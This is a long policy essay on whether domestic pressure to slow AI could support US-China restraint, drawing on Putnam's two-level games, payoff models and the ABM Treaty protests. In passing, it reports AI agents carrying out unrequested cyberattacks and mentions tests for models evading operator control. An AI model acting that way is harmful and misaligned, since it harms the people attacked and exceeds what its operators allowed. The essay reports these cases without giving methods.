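# Can domestic pressure to slow AI support mutual restraint between the United States and China?

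## What is the case for building mutual AI restraint on domestic pressure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think needed a human mind, such as writing, programming and scientific research. Companies in the United States and China train the most capable models, known as frontier models, on huge amounts of data with many thousands of specialised chips. Each government regards AI as a large part of its rivalry with the other.

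Many people in both countries, and in Europe, would like some AI development to go slower. They include voters, workers, judges, regulators, towns that don't want a data centre nearby, and some of the people who build the models. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. A domestic brake is anything inside a country that slows AI there, such as a law, a court ruling, a local refusal, a regulator's decision or a company's choice to pause.

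One hope for international AI policy is that if the American and Chinese governments both face pressure at home to slow AI, each might hold back without feeling that it has handed the other a victory. The opposing fear is that only the country with stronger public pressure will slow down.

### Why these two, and why neither will slow alone

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, describes the United States and China as rival superpowers racing to build the most powerful AI systems first because each sees AI as critical to the contest for supremacy (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). In March 2026 the best American model outscored the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford University figures reported in Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down,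 will China follow suit* (2026). With a gap that small, a slowdown in either country alone might change who leads without slowing frontier progress much, and a slowdown in Europe alone would not stop either country from racing ahead.

Each country has a standard reason not to slow down first. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that President Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, and has said repeatedly that the nation that leads on the technology "wins". Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argued in a 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. Beijing worries that slowing down would leave it further behind. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe both fears in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) and call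 the result a prisoner's dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, a mutual race, and holding back alone. Racing is the better move whatever the rival does, so both race, though both would prefer that neither did. An assurance game differs only in that each side most wants mutual restraint, and races only because it fears that the other will. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, seems to have an assurance game in mind when she writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that something constrains the other too. News that the rival's own public is slowing it down is reassuring in an assurance game, but irrelevant at best in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has settled which game Washington and Beijing are playing, and they may not both be playing the same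 one.

Some writers doubt the premise of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and argues that the story told since then may misrepresent what China wants. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating every advance as one side's gain and the other's loss makes safety cooperation politically harder just when it is most needed. Even if they are right, a government that believes it is in a race will act as though it is.

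In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called even a substantial slowdown in AI untenable. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) argued that if every company in the democracies slowed, authoritarian countries would simply keep going. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development since about that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei wanted to limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a halt infeasible and undesirable. He wanted this pacing alongside continued American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is probably why China's foreign ministry answered the September essay with a remark about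 "fearmongering".

### Development and deployment

In much of the public argument about "slowing AI", people do not distinguish frontier development from deployment, though the two can move at quite different speeds. Frontier development is training and improving the most capable models. Deployment is releasing models and using them in products, workplaces, public services or weapons.

A company can withhold a model from the public for months while using it to build the next one. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that slowing American companies' release of new capabilities therefore need not slow their internal progress by nearly as much. National regulation can also leave progress largely intact. Sheehan writes that over four years China built the world's most extensive AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. They include mandatory registration and testing of models,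 labels on AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. The number of rules a country adopts is therefore a poor measure of how much it has slowed AI development.

The two countries also have different strategies. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that frontier capability brings an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems will matter more in the end. If that is right, the same restriction would harm each country's strategy to a different degree. A moratorium on new data centres would directly hinder the American strategy, whereas a Chinese rule about companion chatbots would restrict almost nothing that worries Washington.

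One complication is that American labs might be able to pace the frontier by themselves without losing their lead. Foreign labs may owe some of their progress to American models that the public can already use, in which case slower American releases would slow them too. *America First* raises this possibility, admits that it is speculation, and calls for measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American ones.

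### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case for building mutual restraint on domestic pressure has five premises.

1. A government faces pressure at home to slow AI.
2. Because of that pressure, it can accept limits that it would otherwise refuse.
3. The rival government faces such pressure too.
4. Each side can see what the other is doing.
5. The limits bear on what the rival fears.

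If all five premises are true, the two governments can exercise restraint together, and public pressure in each country partly replaces the trust they would otherwise need. Later sections test each premise, first against Cold War arms control and then against what is slowing AI at the end of 2026.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, that domestic pressure changes which agreements a leader could get approved at home, a set the political scientist Robert Putnam called the win-set. Without this premise, the pressure slows one country and implies nothing about its foreign policy. The premise could easily be false, because a leader under pressure can also blame a foreign rival. Trump has said that China is driving the anger at American data centres, a claim that residents dispute, according to a headline carried by The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*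 (2026). A president who believes China is behind the protests will not treat them as a mandate to negotiate with it.

The third premise requires the rival to face domestic pressure strong enough to do it some harm, but the pressure need not look the same in both countries. American pressure might come from voters and judges, and Chinese pressure from officials who worry about social order.

On the fourth, China plainly sees American worry about AI. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, opened with a flash poll at a Yale event for chief executives in which 93 percent called AI safety threats real, and argued that no country can resolve AI's risks alone. The article is evidence that Beijing follows the American debate, but not that Beijing could tell if an American lab had slowed a training run.

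The split between development and deployment matters for the fifth premise. Washington fears that China will catch up at the frontier, so even a strict Chinese limit on deployment gives it little reason to relax.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that domestic pressure could support restraint can mean three rather different things.

The weakest form of mutual restraint is parallel restraint, in which each side holds back for its own reasons, without a bargain. It requires little beyond the first and third premises. Neither government has to accept foreign limits or verify the other's conduct, though a government that cannot see what its rival is doing will find its own restraint harder to defend at home.

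Reciprocal restraint is a stronger claim: each side holds back because the other does, and only for as long as the other does. All five premises matter here, since a government can't respond to a step that it can't see or doesn't care about. Wagman's proposal for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust roughly fits this category, although "enforceable" suggests something firmer. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls on the two governments to discuss pacing in their official talks, which would be a first step towards reciprocal restraint.

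The strongest form of mutual restraint is a verified agreement, in which the two sides settle on limits and each can check that the other is keeping them. Amodei's plan works toward this in three steps. Outside evaluators would first get employee-like access inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate on limits, and finally they would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, though the plan acknowledges that compliance would be difficult to check. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai drew from an Anthropic report the point that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so a pause would have to be simultaneous, cover leading laboratories in several countries and be open to effective verification. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures now, so that the option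 exists later. Few observers expect such an agreement soon. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw room for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. The September summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) but no limits on either side's models.

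Cooperation without restraint is a fourth category, easily confused with the other three. Zhang and Du argue that the United States has an interest in working with China to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software, even if it does not slow its AI, trust China or share its models. They may well be right, but the success of such cooperation would not be evidence that either country had exercised restraint.

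### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan published the most carefully worked-out version of the weakest claim in July 2026 and calls it "AI safety in parallel". In his view, the two countries will not move in lockstep. Each will keep advancing the technology, but will also act to reduce the dangers because it thinks its own security requires that, whatever the other does. He thinks the decisions that matter are made inside the two countries, out of national and political self-interest.

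He thinks that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. One reason is the rivalry, in which each government sees AI as decisive and trust is unrealistic. The other is that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep these systems safe as they grow more powerful. It therefore matters more at this stage that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. A treaty signed today might fix the wrong rules in place.

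Sheehan still sees a use for talks. The two sides could share information about emerging threats and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control. Some of this sharing is risky, because learning to test for an ability can also mean learning how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, officials can discuss general approaches to testing.

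The talks would also let each side judge how well the other understands the dangers. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, American officials can't just take their word for it, but a long conversation tends to reveal whether anyone on the Chinese side has thought hard about it. Sheehan expects that without this information, leaders in both countries will assume their rival has dropped safety to move faster. A syndicated column in Jewish World Review similarly said the talks should aim to show each side enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion in check, rather than to reach a package deal.

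Sheehan firmly opposes letting China offer more work on safety in return for looser American export controls on chips. He argues that safety is a hard, shifting problem that takes sustained effort, and that a government that treats it as a concession to another country will do it half-heartedly. If that trade is all Chinese officials want, he says, the Americans should walk away. This puts him at odds with much of ordinary bargaining theory, in which linking issues is how two sides with different priorities reach a deal at all. It also means his proposal gives Beijing no reason to do more than it already wanted to do.

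Sheehan's support for the larger argument is limited in two ways. First, he hardly mentions public pressure. In his account, each government acts on its own assessment of the danger, and politics appears only in parentheses. Second, he does not ask either country to slow down. Safety in parallel counts as restraint only in the loose sense that each side develops AI within some limits it chooses for itself. He concedes that this approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

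### Why a rival might simply wait

If Beijing can see that courts, state laws and local refusals will slow American AI labs whatever China does, it gains nothing by offering restraint in return. Its sensible course is to say encouraging things, keep building and let the gap close. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy 2026) gives the popular form of this objection, and Euronews makes a quieter version when it observes that a country that has almost caught up does not typically agree to slow down. The objection is strongest if domestic pressure constrains the United States but not China. The American government could not easily fix this by threatening to lift the constraints, since a president can cancel or restart a weapons programme but cannot stop and restart a protest movement at will.

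The harm from waiting depends partly on how long the contest lasts. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter's reply to Anthropic's paper, disputes the assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years. It notes that Amodei earlier gave 2026 or 2027 as the date for transformative AI, while the newer paper looks to 2028. A lag of some months would be a minor setback if the date keeps moving, but it could decide the outcome if the contest really lasts only two years. A government that expected so short a contest would fight domestic limits on AI before it considered offering them to another country.

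## How does pressure at home change what leaders can agree abroad?

The idea that pressure at home can give a leader more room abroad comes mainly from Putnam's (1988) study of economic diplomacy, *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, which begins with the 1978 summit of Western leaders in Bonn. The Americans wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more to pull other countries out of the slump that followed the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese replied that prudent governments shouldn't have to bail out spendthrift ones, and the Germans also complained about how much oil America imported.

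The leaders traded commitments at Bonn. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra German stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, President Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth in Japan. More surprisingly, the governments then did nearly everything they had promised.

Putnam argues that a minority inside each government already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. Officials in Schmidt's own office, along with his party and the trade unions, favoured more stimulus but could not get past the Finance Ministry, their coalition partners and the bankers. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let the other leaders at the summit push him into a policy he privately liked. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil.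 A Japanese finance official attributed his own country's decision 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, and neither would have been enough alone.

The pressure at Bonn came largely from ministries, parties and organised interests, with no mass movement behind it, and from people who were losing the argument at home. Had the German expansionists already won, Schmidt would have had little to trade, because Germany would have adopted the stimulus anyway. The equivalent in AI is an American or Chinese faction that wants limits and cannot get them alone, but could if the other country accepted limits too. Limits that courts and towns impose anyway are less useful in a bargain, because the rival benefits from them without making concessions.

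### Two tables and one agreement

Putnam pictures each leader at two tables, facing foreign leaders at the international table (Level I) and legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at the domestic table (Level II). The leader has to make the same move at both tables, even though a move that makes sense at one can be ruinous at the other.

An agreement negotiated between governments (Level I) needs ratification at home (Level II). Ratification here means any domestic process that can approve or block a deal, such as a two-thirds vote in the US Senate or a trade union's decision about whether to go along with an austerity programme that its government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. It doesn't require a democracy. The Japanese military had a special say over a naval treaty in 1930, and in a one-party state the people who can block a deal are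 mostly officials.

The win-set is the set of agreements that would pass at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because both countries must accept the same text, and if a legislature amends it, the leaders have to negotiate again.

A country's win-set is the range of agreements its leaders could get approved at home. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. In the talks between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Once it was clear that the two win-sets didn't overlap at all, Putnam writes, war became virtually inevitable.

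Suppose Washington and Beijing are discussing a mutual delay, a fixed number of months between finishing a new AI model and releasing it. In this illustration, American campaigners would block a delay under 2 months as a sham, and companies and China hawks would block one over 8 months. Chinese leaders could accept a delay of up to 3 months.

| Situation | Delay the US can ratify | Delay China can ratify | Delay both can ratify |
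|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 to 8 months | 0 to 3 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Pressure in China raises its limit | 2 to 8 months | 0 to 6 months | 2 to 6 months |
| US campaigners refuse anything under 4 | 4 to 8 months | 0 to 3 months | none |

Both changes come from people who want AI to go slower, but they have opposite effects. Pressure in China raises the longest delay that Beijing can accept, which widens the range of possible deals from one month to four. Pressure in the United States raises the shortest delay that Washington can accept, leaving no deal that both governments can accept.

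The effect of domestic pressure also depends on which country's limit is the obstacle. If American opposition to AI grew until the Senate would accept a 12-month delay, the starting range would still be 2 to 3 months, because China's ceiling limits it.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam groups the influences on the win-set under preferences, institutions and tactics. The most important factor under preferences is how much people would lose without an agreement. Those who would lose little are more willing to reject a deal, which is why he expects small-town barbers to be more isolationist than international bankers. People who fear that an unlimited AI race will end in catastrophe would concede a lot to get a deal with China, but a town that objects to a data centre on its outskirts can refuse the permit without one.

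The kind of disagreement at home also matters. On some issues, everybody wants the same thing and people differ only over how hard to push for it. For example, no American senator complained that a treaty cut Soviet missiles too deeply. On such issues, hawks and doves oppose each other, and the hawks make a deal harder to ratify.

On other issues, people want different things, and that division can make more agreements possible. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B. If 45 percent of people would accept only A, another 45 percent only B, and the last 10 percent either one, then A and B would each pass with 55 percent. If both of the larger groups would accept only A, B would fail, so the more united country has fewer deals open to it. Pressure over AI may be divided in this way. Unions worried about jobs would care about deployment, while safety researchers would care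 about frontier training, and a leader could perhaps win a majority for limits on either.

Wide public attention tends to shrink the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, because it brings in people who don't much mind if the talks fail. Putnam thinks this happened to both sides over the Panama Canal treaty, and it is one reason diplomats like secrecy. President Woodrow Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919, touring the country to rally voters behind the Versailles Treaty, and failed. This weakens the hope that a mass movement against AI will make a treaty easier. The movement might make some voters mind more if talks fail, but it would also turn a technical negotiation into a public fight.

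A country's political institutions affect its win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. Thirty-four of the hundred US senators can block a treaty, and the separation of powers makes the American win-set smaller than most. Disciplined parties make win-sets larger because leaders can count on their own side. Independence from the public also makes them larger, so a secure dictator can promise more than an elected president.

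Negotiators can also enlarge a win-set themselves. They can offer concessions to doubters. These matter most when they move swing voters, regardless of their value to the country as a whole. Negotiators can also offer something that domestic politics could not supply. Suppose a majority opposes freeing oil prices, but some of its members would accept it in exchange for export jobs. A German promise to expand its economy might create those jobs, something no domestic vote could do. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. It is the most plausible way for a rival's restraint to matter in AI politics, because an American who opposes slowing down alone might accept a slowdown that also bound China, and only a negotiation with China can create that option.

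Pressure from abroad can directly shift opinion at home, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. Messages from foreigners sometimes encourage a domestic minority, as they did in Germany in 1978. They can also provoke a backlash, which he expects more often when people see the foreign source as an adversary. A Chinese official who praised American campaigners for a slowdown would probably hurt their cause, especially while a president blames China for the protests.

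### Promises a leader can't keep, and the use of tied hands

Most writing about cooperation between rivals focuses on deliberate cheating. Putnam adds involuntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise because people at home block it. The Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato, for example, could not keep a promise he made to President Nixon about textiles. In the mid-1980s the Germans hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that the Reagan administration could cut the budget deficit, even if its promise to do so was sincere. Other governments have trouble telling voluntary from involuntary defection, and a leader who has changed course can blame the legislature. An American president who promised Beijing that every US lab would observe a release delay might lose in Congress or the courts, and Beijing would have to decide whether the president had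 meant to keep the promise.

Domestic limits can also strengthen a leader's bargaining position. Putnam takes this point from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". A leader who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything less may get a better deal. American negotiators used this argument with Panama, warning several times that the canal treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. Schelling also saw a risk that a negotiator would commit to a position the other side could not accept, leading to stalemate.

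In the release-delay example, pressure at home can either lengthen the agreed delay or prevent a deal. If China can accept up to 6 months and American campaigners refuse anything under 4, any deal must set a delay of 4 to 6 months, longer than the 2 months Beijing might have held out for. If China's limit is 3 months, the same refusal rules out a deal. Campaigners would need to know China's true limit before choosing their demand, and Chinese negotiators have good reason to understate it.

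Schelling's advantage belongs to leaders whose public is harder to satisfy than they are. When the public wants a deal more than its leader does, and everyone knows that rejecting one would hurt the leader at home, the other side gains considerable leverage. Putnam gives the example of the Vietnam War, when American discontent clearly affected the agreement from the Paris talks. An American president under strong pressure to slow AI may be in much the same position, since Beijing could offer little and wait.

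A leader can also refuse a deal that would pass at home. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have tolerated. Wilson would not consent to them, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Pressure at home can widen the range of deals that would pass without making a president want any of them.

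### Putting a price on racing

A win-set contains the agreements that would pass. Knowing the win-set isn't enough to judge whether a government would hold back without an agreement, or keep to one when it could gain by cheating. To judge that, it helps to go back to the prisoner's dilemma and add numbers, which are again illustrative.

Let each country get 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. A country that races while the other restrains gets 4, and a country that restrains alone gets −1. Now suppose that racing carries a domestic cost, *d*, made up of lost votes, lawsuits, strikes or unrest, in the same units as the other payoffs. One country's payoffs are then:

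| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 4 − *d* | 1 − *d* |

If the rival restrains, racing is the better choice when 4 − *d* is more than 3, so when *d* is below 1. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 1 − *d* is more than −1, so when *d* is below 2.

When *d* is below 1, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The protests hurt the government but don't change its choice.

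When *d* is between 1 and 2, the best reply to restraint is restraint and the best reply to racing is racing, which makes this an assurance game. The choice then depends on the probability *p* that the rival restrains itself. The expected payoff from restraint is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1. The expected payoff from racing is (4 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1 − *d*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is greater than 2 − *d*. If *d* is 1.2, a government must be more than 80 percent confident that its rival will restrain itself before it does the same. If *d* is 1.8, it needs to be only more than 20 percent confident. In this range, domestic pressure makes up for some of the missing trust, as its advocates hope.

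Once *d* is above 2, the country restrains itself no matter what the rival does. The rival then doesn't have to offer anything in return, and if its own *d* is below 1, its best move is to race.

Suppose the domestic cost of racing, *d*, is 1.5 in one country and 0.5 in the other. The country at 0.5 always races. The country at 1.5 would restrain if it were more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too, but it knows the rival will race, so it races as well. The country with the stronger protests gets −0.5 and the other gets 0.5, and both would have done better under mutual restraint. Raising the first country's *d* to 2.5 would leave its government even worse off, because it would restrain alone while the rival got 3.5, more than the 3 it could get from mutual restraint. Raising the *rival's* cost of racing above 1 would help.

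The thresholds of 1 and 2 depend on the payoffs. The lower one is what a country gains by racing when its rival holds back (4 minus 3), and the upper one is what it loses by holding back when its rival races (1 minus −1). For a government that thinks AI supremacy will decide which country dominates this century, both thresholds would be far higher than the penalty from losing a few seats in Congress. The value of *d* can be negative if voters reward a leader for trying to beat China.

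Repeating the game helps because players who expect to meet again have less reason to cheat, as Putnam notes, following other theorists of cooperation. Suppose that each country restrains until the other races, and then races for good. Let *w* be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with this one, from 0 to 1. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if *w* is at least (1 − *d*)/3. For the country with *d* at 0.5, that is only one-sixth, so restraint might last even under lopsided pressure, as long as the other country could credibly threaten to start racing again. The country with *d* at 1.5 can make that threat, because it prefers racing to being the only one holding back. A country with *d* above 2 has no reason to carry it out. Domestic pressure can therefore be too strong for a country to get something in return for its restraint.

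This analysis assumes that the public punishes its government equally for racing whether or not the rival races. Voters may be more forgiving when the other side started it. If they punish only a country that races alone, no amount of pressure will make a government hold back regardless of what its rival does, so the rival can't race and count on the other side's restraint. But each government then needs more confidence that the other will hold back. With *d* at 1.5, the threshold rises from 50 to 80 percent. Polls that ask whether people want AI to slow down, without mentioning what China is doing, don't show whether voters would be more forgiving if China were racing.

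### Who can sell restraint at home

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a hawk can make peace more easily than a dove because nobody suspects a hawk of weakness. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) apply this idea to how much a president must concede to get a treaty ratified. In their formal model, a president signs an arms treaty, and the president and a few expert senators know whether the other country will comply, but most senators don't. Those senators know that a dovish president would like to cut weapons even if the other country cheated, so they learn little about the treaty's safety from a dove's signature, whereas a hawk would sign only a safe treaty.

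A dovish president can get a treaty ratified by winning over a well-informed senator who is more hawkish than the rest. That senator will want something in exchange, usually higher defence spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. This concession is called the ratification premium. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the president traded for it, because the senator would demand a larger concession to back an unsafe treaty, and colleagues can see how large the concession was.

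Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. The Senate approved Nixon's 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, SALT I, by 88 votes to 2. The military chiefs asked for new submarines and bombers in return, something Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter's follow-up, SALT II, came to depend on Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democratic senator who, with two colleagues, wanted defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent in real terms. Carter had asked for 3 percent and eventually announced about 4. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty.

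The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 nuclear arms treaty with Russia without a dissenting vote. Barack Obama's New START was similar in many ways, but it passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, after he had committed about $85 billion over a decade to modernising nuclear weapons.

Four cases can't prove much, and the pairs differ in more than the president's reputation. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and American politics had grown more partisan by 2010, which Kreps and colleagues admit is hard to separate from hawkishness. Still, the pattern points to a problem that advocates of public pressure on AI may not like. A leader whose voters punish racing severely looks to the Senate like a dove, someone who would slow down whether or not China did. The stronger the pressure, the less that leader's signature reassures anyone, and the more the leader must offer senators in return. For an AI agreement,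 this premium might be more money for military AI or faster permits for data centres, which could cancel part of the restraint. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the extra American spending that came with its treaties, but Beijing might object if the premium meant more American AI.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used an experiment to test the hawk's advantage with ordinary voters more directly. They concluded that hawks are better placed at home to start a reconciliation with an enemy. In the spring of 2017, they asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans to imagine a president in 2027 facing very tense relations with China over the Arctic (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Some people, chosen at random, read that the president was a hawk, and the others that he was a dove. Half then learned that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises in the Arctic, and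 half that he had left things as they were.

Conciliation was unpopular for both kinds of president. Compared with doing nothing, it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. When China took advantage, they punished both presidents, the dove more than the hawk. When China responded with friendship, the dove still lost some approval, but the hawk gained some, the only gain for any president in the experiment. People were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and it also made him look moderate.

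The gap between 35 and 12 is large, but the experiment concerned troops in the Arctic and involved no companies or unions that stood to gain or lose. The finding that peace gestures are unpopular may not apply to AI either, if enough voters already want it to slow down for reasons unrelated to China. The experiment also used an imaginary president. When discussing Donald Trump's 2018 talks with North Korea, Mattes and Weeks thought that his reputation might help him at home, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted it in a companion article.

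Nearly all of this research assumes a leader who faces voters. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that where voters can't remove the leader, the hawk's advantage reverses and doves do better. An autocrat has little need to persuade the public that a deal is sound, and the senior officials who might object are already well informed, so a hawkish reputation gives them no new information. The outcome depends on whether the leader wants the deal. The most promising pairing would therefore be a hawk in the democracy and a dove in the autocracy, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Mao Zedong seems to have understood the advantage of a hawk on the democratic side. He told Nixon that he preferred rightists because they could do what those on the left only talked about.

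Goldfien tests the theory on two successes, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, both of which had the pairing the theory favours. These cases show how the mechanism might work, but they can't show how often other pairings fail. If he is right, American campaigners should care more about what Xi Jinping and the officials around him want than about whether the Chinese public is restless.

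### Where the two-level model falls short

Putnam calls the two-level game a metaphor and hopes that others will turn it into a theory. He concedes that a testable version needs a theory of domestic politics that specifies who has power and what they want. Without one, the model can be used to explain almost anything after the fact. For example, a leader's small win-set could explain either good terms or collapsed talks. Predicting anything about AI would require estimating each side's limits in advance, and in the release-delay example a difference of one month decides whether there is a deal.

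Kreps and colleagues see a limit to Schelling's advantage. A president might use stubborn senators to extract better terms abroad, but the senators can't commit themselves not to ask for more once the president has signed, so the president still has to bargain at home. Kreps and colleagues' own model treats the foreign government as passive and leaves out voters. Leaving out voters is defensible for arms control, because just before the New START vote, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. They also note that few interest groups lobby on arms control, whereas many lobby on trade, and each of those may want something in return for its support and can brief Congress itself. AI, with its companies, unions and angry towns, looks much more like trade.

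The model also leaves out direct alliances between groups in different countries. Putnam admits this, citing mining companies that the home and host governments both consult in private. AI has many similar actors, including chip makers with customers in both countries and scientists who have worked in both. The win-set also applies only where there is an agreement to ratify. Parallel restraint involves no text and no vote, so a government can hold back, or quietly stop holding back, without seeking approval.

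Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that leaders often misjudge each other's domestic politics. A rival's protests can reassure a government only if it notices them and judges their strength correctly. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other capitals. Most American officials missed Schmidt's political maneuvering over the stimulus, even though West Germany was an ally with a free press.

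## Did protests against missile-defence sites help produce the ABM Treaty?

In late 1968, Americans living near planned missile-defence sites began protests that drove the sites away from the cities. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which left each country only a token defence against the other's nuclear missiles. Domestic pressure may have led to this mutual restraint, but the order of events alone doesn't show that it did.

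An ABM system uses radar to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. In the 1960s the interceptors carried nuclear warheads too. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to destroy its cities in retaliation. If one side could weaken that retaliation by defending its cities, the other had a reason to build more missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, quotes a 1972 briefing in which Kissinger told Congress that nationwide defences on both sides would lead both to add missiles and warheads to get through, and that these would create pressure for more interceptors.

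The Soviet Union had already built a rudimentary missile-defence system around Moscow, with fewer than 100 interceptors. According to *Stopping Sentinel* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), the Pentagon used it as an excuse to develop thousands of MIRVs, warheads carried several to a missile that can each hit a different target.

### How domestic politics built Sentinel

For years, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, resisted the Army's requests for an ABM system. He thought the technology was premature and the money would be better spent on getting American missiles through Soviet defences, and he feared an arms race. He also tried and failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit their defences.

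President Lyndon Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) explains that Johnson feared Republicans would accuse him in the next election of allowing an "ABM gap". China had also just exploded its first hydrogen bomb. In September McNamara announced a compromise called Sentinel, a "thin" defence against the few crude missiles that China might soon have. So the first effect of domestic politics was to start the programme.

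Sentinel's main interceptor, the Spartan, had a range of about 400 miles, so the Army could have put its bases well away from cities, but eight of the first ten areas it chose to survey were near major cities. Critics suspected that the Pentagon wanted to be able to expand Sentinel into a "thick" defence against the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, later admitted at a public briefing that this might happen.

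### Bombs in the backyard

Seattle had been planning to turn Fort Lawton, an old Army base inside the city, into a park when the Army decided to keep it for Sentinel. The mayor led the opposition, joined by a coalition that ranged from the Audubon Society to the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Even Senator Henry Jackson, one of the strongest supporters of missile defence, conceded that the Army could perhaps find another site. The Army then tried Bainbridge Island, across Puget Sound, but residents there objected too.

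A few physicists at Argonne National Laboratory started the campaign around Chicago. One of them, John Erskine, read about the planned site in his local paper, and the group studied the subject for two weeks before going to the press. In Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump as a site, nearly 400 people came to a meeting and all but about 25 opposed the plan. The Army switched to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb, and sent Foster and a general to make the case. The general insisted that an accidental nuclear explosion could not happen. The physicists handed out a map of the sixty square miles that such an explosion would flatten, and one village board after another voted against the site.

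Time reported that residents of Lynnfield, near Boston, learned their town had been chosen when they heard a pile driver one summer night. More than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing in nearby Reading. A former Army research official in the audience wrote to Foster the next morning that if the rest of the country felt the same way, there was a very good chance Congress would have to cancel the system.

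Most of the protesting scientists thought the arms race was much more dangerous than an accident in the suburbs. They stressed accidents because that was what people would listen to, and Primack and von Hippel admit that this disillusioned some of them. Because the scientists stressed accidents, the government could also answer much of the protest by moving the sites.

### Safeguard and the Senate

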